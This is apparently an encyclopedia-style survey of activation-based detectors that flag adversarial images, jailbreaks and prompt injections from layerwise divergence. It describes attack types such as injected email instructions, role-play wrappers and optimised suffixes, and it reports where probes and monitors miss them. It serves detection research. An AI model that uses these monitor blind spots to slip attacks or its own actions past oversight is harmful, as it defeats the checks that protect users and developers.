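# Layerwise divergence between clean and perturbed activations as an early warning signal

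## How clean and perturbed activations are compared

Layerwise divergence is the difference, at each layer of a neural network, between the internal activity an ordinary input produces and the activity a manipulated or unfamiliar one produces. Researchers study it as a possible warning signal because, if the two differ partway through the network, a monitor could in principle flag the input before the network returns a wrong label or writes a harmful answer. Such detectors have existed for image classifiers since the 2010s, and much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers disagree about how soon the difference appears and how well a detector built on some attacks works on others, partly because papers use the same name for different measurements.

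### Layers, activations and perturbed inputs

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. This result is the layer's activation, or hidden state. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) write an image classifier as a chain of functions $f_1, \dots, f_L$, so that the activation of an image $x$ at layer $k$ is $z_k(x) = f_k(\dots f_1(x))$. A final step turns the last layer's activation into a label.

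Language models have a second dimension. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for every token at every layer. In the notation of Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, the vector for token $t$ at layer $l$ is

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_t) + \text{MLP}^l(x_t).$$

Each layer adds two terms to each token's vector. The attention term mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term, computed by a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. Because every token has a vector at every layer, a prompt of a few hundred tokens produces thousands of vectors, and most detectors discard nearly all of them. They usually keep only those from the last token of the prompt. Each token can receive information only from the tokens before it, so the last position is the only one that can draw on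 the whole prompt.

Layer numbers are not directly comparable between models of different depths. Layer 20 is close to the end of a 25-layer model but before the middle of a 49-layer one. *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests five models with 25 to 49 layers and converts each layer number to a relative depth between 0 and 1.

The term "perturbed input" covers several quite different kinds of input. An adversarial example is usually an image with a small deliberate change, often invisible to a person, that makes a classifier mislabel it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a language model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve families of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes, persuasive paraphrases and translations into Zulu. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material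 the model reads, such as an email or a retrieved web page, and the model follows it against the wishes of its user or developer. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies these attacks. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data and need not be malicious. For example, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses photographs of house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles.

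The obvious clean version of an adversarial image is the same image without the perturbation. A jailbreak, however, may share only its purpose with the plain request, so someone has to choose its clean version.

### A pair in the laboratory, a single input in use

In a paired comparison, researchers run the clean input and the perturbed one through the same network and take the difference at each layer. For images, Yun and colleagues use a normalised squared distance,

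$$d_k(x, x') = \frac{\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x) \rVert^2}{D_k},$$

where $D_k$ is the number of entries in the layer's vector. Without that division a wide layer would look more disturbed than a narrow one simply because it has more numbers to add up. (The ratio of $d_{k+1}$ to $d_k$ then gives the amplification from one layer to the next.)

Studies of language models more often use cosine distance,

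$$1 - \frac{\langle h, h' \rangle}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert},$$

which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Guo and colleagues compute it alongside a relative distance, the size of the change as a share of the clean vector's length. The two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96 across 200 combinations of attack and model, so the choice between them probably matters less than the choice of pairs. Theirs match each attacked run with a clean run on the same underlying task: 500 pairs for each of 40 attacks on each of five models, or 100,000 in all. They kept the attacks that failed, so that the sample would not lean towards the ones that worked. But the difference within a pair still includes everything the attack added, such as a cipher or a long role-play, and a harmless cipher would move the activations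 too.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmless changes to the input move a model's activations. The study corrupted ordinary test questions with errors such as typos, scanning errors and random capitals, then took the cosine distance between the clean and corrupted activations at every layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, small open models from Microsoft and Google, the divergence was large at the start of the network and shrank with depth. In three other models it began small and grew. The size of the divergence also did not track how many correct answers a model lost. On a further set of typos, Llama-3-8B showed about five times the final-layer divergence of Phi-3.5, yet it kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, against 60–72% for Phi-3.5.

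A paired distance therefore means little without a baseline from benign changes. Yun and colleagues built their baseline from random crops, flips and noise before they looked at any attack, and they count a disturbance as abnormal only if it grows faster than the benign changes do.

A detector in use cannot make these comparisons, because a jailbreak prompt sent to a chatbot arrives without a clean version. The detector can only compare its one input with stored normal activations or with a boundary learned beforehand. Guo and colleagues use pairs only to find patterns offline, and their running detector gets a single prompt and a bank of benign references. *A Few Large Shifts* also switches from pairs to single inputs for detection. Its detector uses small networks, trained on benign images, to reconstruct earlier activations from the last one, and flags an input when the reconstruction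 is poor.

An attack can move a prompt's activation far from its clean version and still leave it well within the ordinary spread of activations from unrelated prompts. A large distance between the paired activations at some layer is therefore only a reason to try a detector there.

One long-standing way to store a picture of normal is the Mahalanobis distance. At each layer, Lee and colleagues record the average activation $\mu_c$ of every class in the training data, together with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how activations vary around those averages. The distance of a new input is then

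$$\min_c \; (z_k(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z_k(x) - \mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to shifts in directions where the training images vary less, so ordinary variation adds little to the distance. The *MechAudit-40* detector applies this distance to benign prompts and pairs it with a classifier trained on known attacks, raising an alert if either score crosses its threshold.

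The other common tool is the probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a way to see what information is easy to read from each layer. The method freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations. The classifier's score for an activation $h$ is $\text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. With one probe per layer, the results can be plotted against depth. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained probes for harmfulness on 3,600 prompts, and their accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

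A Mahalanobis score needs only normal data, while a probe also needs labelled attacks. The probe learns whatever features separate the attacks from the benign data. It may therefore separate them by topic or format unless the benign data includes hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks.

### Onset, peak and the embedding layer

The usual measure of separation at a layer is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Plotting a measure like this against depth shows the onset layer, where two groups of inputs first separate beyond what the surface text or pixels allow, and the peak layer, where they separate best.

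A signal can begin many layers before the final one. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks how strongly the last token's activation points along a learned "harm direction" in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model. For harmful prompts, the value stays near zero until about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends at roughly 0.4 or more. Measuring only the final layer would reveal a strong signal but not where it began.

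Most papers report only the layer where the signal peaks, because they want a working detector. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, try several layers and keep the one that classifies best. The probe layers in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) were chosen by the same kind of search, which picked layer 24 for a Qwen model and layer 20 for a Gemma model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) looks directly at activations about two thirds of the way through the model, where malicious and benign prompts are easiest to tell apart. These choices make sense for building a detector, but they don't show how early the signal starts.

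Wen and colleagues report both landmarks, but for a different quantity. They take a run in which the model obeys an injected instruction, replace its activation at one layer with the average from runs in which the model resisted, and count how often the model then resists. In multi-turn conversations with the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, the effect peaks at layer 24 but already exceeds three quarters of its peak at layer 20.

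The words "beyond what the surface text allows" are important in the definition of onset because activations can differ at the embedding layer simply because the prompts contain different tokens, which is already visible in the text. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this layer as a learned lookup table. It turns each token into a vector before the model's first layer, when no token has yet influenced any other. A last-token reading at this point therefore compares only the final token of each prompt. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that AUROC at the embedding layer fell from 1.000 to 0.500 once they matched surface details such as the last token.

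The first few layers after the embedding deserve some of the same suspicion. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an early-layer probe meant to detect harm largely detected topic instead. Its AUROC was only 0.643 for detecting harm, but 0.866 for distinguishing two harmless collections of text.

A simple remedy is to train a classifier on the words alone and measure how much the activations add. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) includes such a baseline, in which word counts separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of about 0.84. Probes on the intact models reached 0.958 to 0.973, so only the gap of a little over 0.1 needs the model's internals to explain it. Even that gap may overstate what the internals add, because word counts ignore word order, which is also a surface feature. A layer should count as the onset only if the probe's curve is clearly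 above a baseline like this one there.

### Two meanings of "early"

A signal can be early in depth, appearing in a shallow layer, or early in time, appearing before the output. The two are nearly the same for an image classifier, which produces its label at the end of a single pass through the layers. A language model first runs the whole prompt through all its layers, then makes a further pass for each new token. A signal at the last token of the prompt therefore comes before the first word of the answer, even if it is in the deepest layer. *GUARD-SLM* classifies the activation at that token as malicious or not, and returns a refusal for malicious ones before the model generates anything. A signal in layer 3 that first appears at the two-hundredth word of the answer is early in depth but too late to stop the answer before it starts.

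When models write out their reasoning before answering, activations can be compared over a longer span of generation. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares final-layer activations for 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts, once just before the reasoning begins and once just before the answer. The two groups are only weakly separated at the start and much more clearly separated by the end. Both readings come from the same layer, so the change is due to time and not depth. The evidence consists of two-dimensional plots and distances between group averages, not tests of a detector. Still, it suggests a tradeoff, because a monitor that waits for the clearer signal lets through the reasoning, which may itself contain unsafe material.

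### From a score to an alarm

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector needs a single one. The usual method is to score a set of benign prompts and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, say 1%, score above it. The share of attacks that score above that threshold is the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a high detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. If every attack outscores exactly 94% of benign prompts, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar case when they tested MTK, a detector that finds a prompt's nearest neighbours at each layer among stored benign and malicious examples, against a suffix attack on Llama-2. The AUROC was 0.942. The detector caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them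 at 7.6%.

The false-alarm rate matters even more because attacks are rare. If 0.1% of a million prompts are attacks, a detector that catches 40% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate flags 400 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Fewer than 4 in 100 of the about 10,390 alerts are real, and the detector misses 600 attacks. That might be tolerable if an alert only triggers a second, slower check, but if every alert triggers a refusal, the system refuses nearly ten thousand harmless prompts to stop 400 attacks.

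The assumed 40% detection rate is close to the best average that *Beyond AUROC* reports across four detectors that read model internals and four language models. At a 1% budget, a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.938 detected an average of 41.6% over the twelve jailbreak families. The attackers used published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detector.

The worked example assumes that the false-alarm rate will stay at 1% on future traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model. If the rate in the worked example rose from 1% to 3%, there would be about 30,000 false alerts alongside the same 400 true ones.

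## The view that attacks diverge at a few identifiable layers

Attacks would be easier to detect if they left most of a network undisturbed and stood out at one or two layers. Yun and colleagues propose that adversarial examples behave this way, and call the idea the "A Few Large Shifts" hypothesis. In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, they inferred the shifts from their own detector's errors on one network. In the revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they measure the shifts on pairs of clean and perturbed images, which is much stronger evidence.

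A classifier's layers gradually sort images into regions, with cats in one and dogs in another. Most small changes to a photograph of a cat stay small from layer to layer. An attacker searches for a change that the layers amplify enough to push the image out of the cat region, and on this view one or two layers do nearly all the amplifying. Earlier research placed the weak point at opposite ends of the network. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found the deepest layers the most discriminative, while *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) traced the weakness to the early layers. The hypothesis requires only that the growth happen in a few layers, whatever their depth.

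### Measuring the jump

The measurement starts from the paired distance $d_k$ and its amplification $A_k$ from one layer to the next. The concentration $C_1$ is the share of all the amplification that the largest jump holds:

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{\max_k A_k}{\sum_k A_k}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon_A$, set at 0.0001, stops the ratio from exploding when $d_k$ is close to zero.

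Suppose the distances at five successive layers are 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.130 and 0.150. The amplifications are about 1.2, 1.1, 10 and 1.2, so the third transition accounts for about 74% of their sum. The distance is largest at the fifth layer, so choosing the layer with the largest distance would miss the jump between the third and fourth layers. However, a ratio ignores absolute size, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.010 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

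Each transition has its own benign bound $b_k$, set three standard deviations above the average amplification under the baseline crops, flips and noise. An image counts as abnormal if its amplification at any transition exceeds that transition's bound.

Yun and colleagues ran this test on twelve combinations of dataset and network. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. The networks were ResNet and VGG, two standard designs, in two sizes each. At least one amplification exceeded its bound for 3.6% of benign transformations and 87.5% of attacked images.

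The four attacks exceeded a bound at different rates. PGD, which takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, did so almost every time. FGSM, which takes one such step, did so for 94% of images. AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks, did so for 80%, and CW, which works on the margin between the right class and a wrong one, for 76%.

On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the amplification. If growth were equal across the seven or eight transitions in each network, each would account for 12.5% to 14%, so the growth is concentrated. But these transitions are between stages, and a stage can contain several layers. A jump between the third and fourth stages of ResNet-34, for example, might still build up over several layers inside the fourth.

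| Dataset | Networks | Where the largest jump most often falls | Share held by the largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | last activation to class scores | 90%, 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | last activation to class scores | 67%, 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | third to fourth stage | 60%, 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | fourth to fifth stage | 80%, 78% |
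| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | third to fourth stage | 76%, 71% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | image to first stage | 53%, 78% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are the least useful for early warning. An attack succeeds by changing the class scores, so a large change in the scores nearly amounts to a successful attack, and by then the network has almost finished. The six combinations with a jump into the last convolutional stage are better evidence because the disturbance grows before the network computes its scores.

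The two ImageNet results for VGG are harder to interpret. The first distance is the pixel change itself, which is tiny by design, so dividing by it can produce a large ratio. Using the benign bounds to judge whether an image is abnormal corrects for this, but the table shows where the raw amplification is largest.

The layer where VGG-11's divergence usually jumps is also different for each of the three datasets. The layers can therefore be identified, but only by measuring that particular network on that kind of data.

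### From a pair of images to a single one

Recovery Testing, the first half of the detector that Yun and colleagues built, checks whether a single image's activations are consistent with one another, so it doesn't require a clean version of the image for comparison.

The method leaves the classifier unchanged. Each intermediate layer from a chosen starting point onwards has its own small reconstruction network, which needs no labels for its training. For a new image, the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real activation at layer $k$ is the error $e_k$. With $n$ layers to reconstruct, the score is

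$$\text{RT}(x) = \big(\log n - H(p)\big)\cdot \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big),$$

where $p$ is the list of errors after a softmax, a function that turns them into shares adding up to 1, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of those shares. The first factor is zero if every layer has the same error and largest if one layer has nearly all of it. The second grows with the average error. A high score therefore needs errors that are both large and uneven.

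The paper proves that a layer's error must rise if the attack moves the real activation further than it moves the reconstruction, by more than twice the ordinary benign error. This condition is sufficient, but whether a given attack meets it has to be tested empirically.

The uneven-error factor is the part of the score closest to the hypothesis, but it mattered least. Removing it lowered the average AUROC over five attacks by about 0.01, while removing the size of the errors lowered it by 0.10. Recovery Testing also uses every layer after its starting point, because the location of the jump isn't known in advance. Its success is therefore weaker support for "a few layers" than the paired measurements are. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) starts from a similar premise, that attacks affect layers unequally, but its detector predicts in the other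 direction, from early layers to deeper ones.

Recovery Testing cannot check the class scores, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. On CIFAR-10 that is where the largest jump usually falls. The second half of the detector, Logit-layer Testing, covers this gap by changing the image slightly and watching how the prediction responds. ("Logits" are the raw class scores.)

The researchers first learn a few image transformations, four at most in their experiments, that move the intermediate activations of benign images while leaving the predictions steady. A new image goes through the classifier once as it is and once under each transformation. For each transformation $g$, the method computes

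$$s_g(x) = \log\big(H(x)\,\Delta\ell_g\big) - \log \Delta z_g,$$

leaving out small constants that keep the logarithms finite. Here $H(x)$ is the classifier's uncertainty about the original image and $\Delta z_g$ is the average movement of the intermediate activations. The remaining term, $\Delta\ell_g$, is the squared distance between full confidence in the original label and the probabilities the classifier gives after the transformation. If the transformation changes the predicted label, $\Delta\ell_g$ is at least one half. The final score averages $s_g$ over the transformations, and it is high when a small internal movement produces a large change in the output. An image that an attack has pushed just over a class boundary should behave like this.

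The two tests catch different images. In the twelve paired comparisons, about 10% of CW images and 11% of AutoAttack images stayed within every amplification bound but had an abnormal Logit-layer score.

To combine the scores, the method converts each to its percentile among benign images, finds the matching point on a standard normal curve, squares the two values and adds them. Squaring makes unusually low scores suspicious as well as unusually high ones.

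### Detection results and benign shift

On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer ResNet, the combined score reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 against FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack, but only 0.960 against Square Attack, which changes patches of the image by trial and error. On ImageNet, its AUROC ranged from 0.912 for CW to nearly 1.000 for PGD. Another detector, BEYOND, did better on Square Attack and on ImageNet's CW images, but it needs a separate pretrained model with about twelve times as many parameters as the classifier.

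The results varied more on a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same general design as language models. The AUROC for CW was nearly 1.000 on both CIFAR datasets, but for PGD it was 0.907 on CIFAR-10 and 0.845 on CIFAR-100. Results from one transformer don't establish how well the method would work on others.

The results are less impressive at fixed thresholds. At a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99% of PGD, 90% of CW, 89% of AutoAttack and 85% of FGSM images. In a separate run at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 58% of FGSM images.

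For AutoAttack, the AUROC was 0.9999, but the detection rate was only 94% even when the threshold let through just half of all benign images. A detector with the second set of results cannot have an AUROC above about 0.96, so the two must come from different runs or settings. The lower figures seem the safer guide to performance in use. None of these attacks tried to evade the detector, and it protects much less well against attacks that do.

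Harmless image changes can also trigger false alarms. Yun and colleagues set the detection threshold for 5% false alarms on clean images, then measured the rate on images with ordinary degradations or adjustments. Brightness and contrast changes left it near 5%, and blur raised it to 6.5%. Gaussian noise raised it to 35% and pixelation to 79%, so a camera with a poor sensor could set off this detector without any attacker.

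Choosing a new threshold from similarly degraded images brought all five rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. But pixelated images require a higher threshold, which also lets more attacks through.

The detector needs no examples of attacks, but it does need benign images that represent those the classifier will receive in use, and someone has to notice when those images change. It also depends on an attack detectably changing either the fit between layers or the stability of the output. Yun and colleagues say the combined score might do worse against attacks that disturb several layers and the class scores together.

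### A reference taken before the attack arrives

Recovery Testing has to estimate what a normal activation would have been. This is sometimes unnecessary when a language model reads outside material, because the model can process the user's request before it processes anything an attacker could have written. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) uses this order of events to detect prompt injection with a detector called TaskTracker.

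Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a line telling the model to forward a contract to a stranger. TaskTracker runs the model on the user's request alone and stores the activation of the last token at each layer. It then runs the model on the request and the email together and takes the same reading. At layer $l$ the difference, or activation delta, is

$$\Delta_l = h_l(\text{request and email}) - h_l(\text{request}).$$

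In both runs, a fixed template surrounds the text with an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out. The model never writes the list. The template is meant to make the current task more prominent in the last token's activation. When Abdelnabi and colleagues let models write the list, the models often gave vague answers or listed tasks that nobody had set.

The delta is a paired comparison that a deployed system can make. However, its reference is the model's state before it reads the email, and a harmless email changes the activations too. TaskTracker therefore needs a probe to distinguish changes caused by harmless text from those caused by an inserted instruction. The researchers trained a linear probe on about 418,000 deltas from clean passages and as many from passages with an inserted instruction. The passages came mainly from a reading-comprehension dataset, and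 the inserted instructions were ordinary questions and tasks, with no jailbreaks or malicious requests.

A second version trains a small network to place the request-only state close to the state after a clean passage and far from the state after an injected one. It raises an alarm when the distance is too large.

A linear probe on one layer was enough to distinguish clean from perturbed activations. In five models with 3.8 billion parameters or more, probes on the first layer had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.83. By layer 7 they reached 0.955 to 0.997, and at layers 15 and 23 they scored at least 0.989 in every model. In the 80-layer Llama-3 70B, the score peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 by the end of the network.

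This supports only part of the local view. A monitor can use a single well-chosen layer, but in most of these models nearly any layer past the early ones would work, so the divergence is not confined to a few layers. Yun and colleagues look for the layer where a disturbance grows, whereas a probe can detect a difference that arose much earlier and persists in later layers.

One test also gives a reason to distrust the early layers. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared passages containing an injected question on the same topic with clean passages. In the smallest model, Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC was 0.98 at the first layer and 0.999 at layer 7. They then rewrote the clean passages to include the same questions as part of the prose, as in "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". The AUROC dropped to 0.618 at the first layer and 0.577 at layer 7, but stayed at 0.989 or more from layer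 15 onwards. Much of the early signal apparently came from the presence of an extra question. The later layers still separated questions addressed to the model from questions that merely appeared in the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open whether the deltas capture the meaning of a task or the structure of the text.

TaskTracker's main assumption is that the user's request is trustworthy and comes separately from the outside material. It offers no comparable protection when a user types a jailbreak, because the attack would already be in the reference. It also treats every instruction in a document as an intrusion, even a harmless one, so a user who asks an assistant to carry out the steps in a document would presumably trigger it.

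Ordinary text can also contain instructions. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked the model Mixtral to summarise real chatbot conversations, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean passages and 1.57 for injected ones. A forceful prompt telling the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation lowered the average distance to 0.54. The false-alarm rate may therefore depend on how a developer words the surrounding prompt.

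An alarm is also a poor predictor of whether the attack will work. Distances were similar whether the model went on to obey the injected instruction, refuse it or not react to it. That may be acceptable for an early warning if the system responds by checking or removing the document and doesn't treat every alarm as a successful attack.

The two runs add some computation, though processing text takes less than generating it. In a trial on Mistral 7B without the template, a linear probe at layer 15 still had an AUROC of 0.999. Such a detector could reuse activations the model already computes, so it would add hardly any computation, but the trial covered only one model.

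## The view that the signal is spread across layers and tokens

A detector that reads one layer at the last token of a prompt works only if evidence of an attack is detectable there. On the competing view, this evidence appears at various tokens and layers, and some of it fades before the last token, so a detector should combine several readings from the same forward pass.

Causal attention gives a reason to expect this for attacks that add text after a harmful request. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix can change the activation at the end of the prompt but not the activations at the request. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this fact in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. Text placed before the request, such as the role-play setup that begins many jailbreaks, can change the activations at the request too.

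### Harmful requests in the middle of a prompt

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) measures how much a last-token probe's performance drops when a jailbreak template surrounds the harmful request. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a component that makes the model refuse runs only if a last-token probe flags the prompt.

Doda trained the three probes, one for each model, on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks. Doda then presented harmful requests from outside the training data, each one both plain and inside templates from HarmBench, a standard collection of attacks. The false-alarm test used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The last two rows of the table give results for Doda's alternative, which scores the whole sequence of tokens.

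| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught, last-token probe | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught, last-token probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest prompts flagged, last-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught, sequence model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| XSTest prompts flagged, sequence model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

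The underlying requests are the same with and without the wrapping, so the wrapping causes the loss. The probes also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in two other collections, so general unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause. A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag at least 23% of XSTest.

Each probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers, which may discard some of the signal. With 1,024 numbers, detection of wrapped requests rose to 78.0% for Llama, but barely changed for Mistral and fell to 55.7% for OLMo3.

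Doda also measured how much of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts falls within the directions the probe can read, and found only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length there. A random set of 64 directions in these 4,096-number activations would capture about 1.6%, so the probes can detect almost none of that difference.

Doda then ran the same probes at every token. In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, Doda found the original request word for word inside the template. In all 279, the probe scored above the threshold somewhere on the request and below it at the last token. On Llama, the average score was 0.998 at the request and 0.174 at the last token. The test does not explain the other 60% of the misses, which had no exact match, presumably because many templates alter the wording.

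Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as on the wrapped harmful requests. The earlier finding that some token in a harmful request makes the probe fire is therefore weaker evidence, since the same happens in every harmless prompt. The probes were trained only on last tokens, which may be why their scores on other tokens are unreliable.

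### Scoring the whole sequence

Doda's alternative starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces each token's activation to the 64 directions in which the training activations vary most. It then uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, with fixed probabilities of staying or switching, and each state produces vectors scattered around its own average. Doda fitted one two-state model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. For the reduced activations $z_{1:T}$ of a new prompt with $T$ tokens of user text, the score is

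$$s(z_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\big].$$

A positive score means the sequence is more probable under the harmful model. Dividing by $T$ keeps a long prompt from getting a large score through length alone. The threshold is the value that best separated the two classes of training prompts, so neither jailbreaks nor XSTest influenced it.

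The method caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that each model's probe had missed: 236 of 250 for Llama, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. It also raised fewer false alarms than the probe on every model, so a more lenient threshold cannot explain the gain.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Doda did not test a version that ignores token order, so the improvement may come from reading more tokens rather than from using their order. The harmless test prompts are also short questions, while the jailbreaks contain long templates. Within each group, the correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, but this doesn't show how a long harmless prompt would score. The most useful missing test is a harmless request inside the same jailbreak templates. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector, and leaves attacks of controlled length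 to future work.

Hu and colleagues provide causal evidence that the last token is not the best place to look. They ran pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" through Qwen2.5-3B. They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one token and three adjacent layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused the harmless request. Over 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Unlike a probe score, this shows that the activations at those positions are enough to cause a refusal.

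Their detector, SALO, slides small learned filters over a block of layers and tokens and keeps each filter's strongest response. They trained it on ordinary prompts after removing the labelled jailbreaks. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms on XSTest, it caught 88.3%, 96.5% and 85.4% of prompts with optimised suffixes on three models, compared with 82.9%, 71.0% and 64.2% for a linear probe. On the third model, Llama-3.1-8B, filters that each covered only one layer and one token still caught 80.0%. Most of the gain over the probe on this model therefore seems to come from reading many positions, while patterns across neighbouring positions added about five points.

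SALO also takes a maximum over tokens, the step that failed for Doda. It probably works for SALO because the filters are trained with the maximum in place, so they learn to respond weakly to every token of a harmless prompt. When Hu and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average, detection of AutoDAN, a method that produces fluent jailbreak prompts, fell from 100% to zero. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) proposes another signal of this kind, the change from token to token in the uncertainty of a middle layer's next-word prediction.

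### The last token at every layer

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, keep to the last token of the prompt but read it at every layer. At each layer their method computes three margins, which are positive when the prompt looks safe. One compares the activation's distances from the average unsafe and average safe training prompt:

$$m_\ell(h) = \lVert h - \mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert h - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}} \rVert.$$

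A second margin makes the same comparison with the eight nearest training prompts of each class, and the third is the score of a linear probe at that layer. Thirteen summary statistics describe each margin's curve across the layers, including its final value, its lowest value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. A logistic regression turns the resulting 39 numbers into a probability.

Across nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety datasets, the average AUROC was 0.955, against 0.941 for the best single layer. A plain logistic regression on the probe scores from all layers reached 0.954, so the elaborate summaries are more useful for interpreting the signal than for improving detection. The advantage over a single layer is larger at a fixed false-alarm rate:

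| False-alarm rate | All datasets, best single layer | All datasets, Geometry-Lite | Hard datasets, best single layer | Hard datasets, Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 43.5% | 48.4% |
| 3% | 56.4% | 64.3% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| 1% | 34.1% | 40.9% | 20.0% | 20.6% |

Sim and Park chose the three hard datasets before comparing methods, to emphasise real users' prompts and human labels. On these datasets, whose prompts are the most like real traffic, the extra layers added 0.6 points at the strictest setting, a 1% false-alarm rate. Results varied by about eight points across models and runs, so this gain is too small to distinguish from no difference.

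The summaries describing which side of the boundary a prompt is on, and how far from it, reached an AUROC of 0.954 by themselves. Those describing movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next reached 0.900 and added almost nothing to the first group. An unsafe prompt usually stays on the unsafe side for many layers, with no distinctive jump. The signal is therefore spread out in that it persists across layers, which does not mean that each layer holds a different piece of it. Every layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers carry largely the same information, and combining them may work mostly by averaging out noise.

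A stronger claim is that different layers miss different attacks. Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and tested them on harmful prompts altered in 16 ways (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026). In Qwen3-4B, the early layers caught most prompts that began by calling the content fictional, but the final layers missed most of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding similar text at the end mainly disrupted the middle layers.

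Their detector, Sentinel, uses these differences to choose layers. It ranks the layers by AUROC and works down the list, skipping any layer whose pattern of detections closely resembles that of a layer already chosen. This leaves five to eight layers. Sentinel joins their last-token activations into one vector and passes it to a small neural network.

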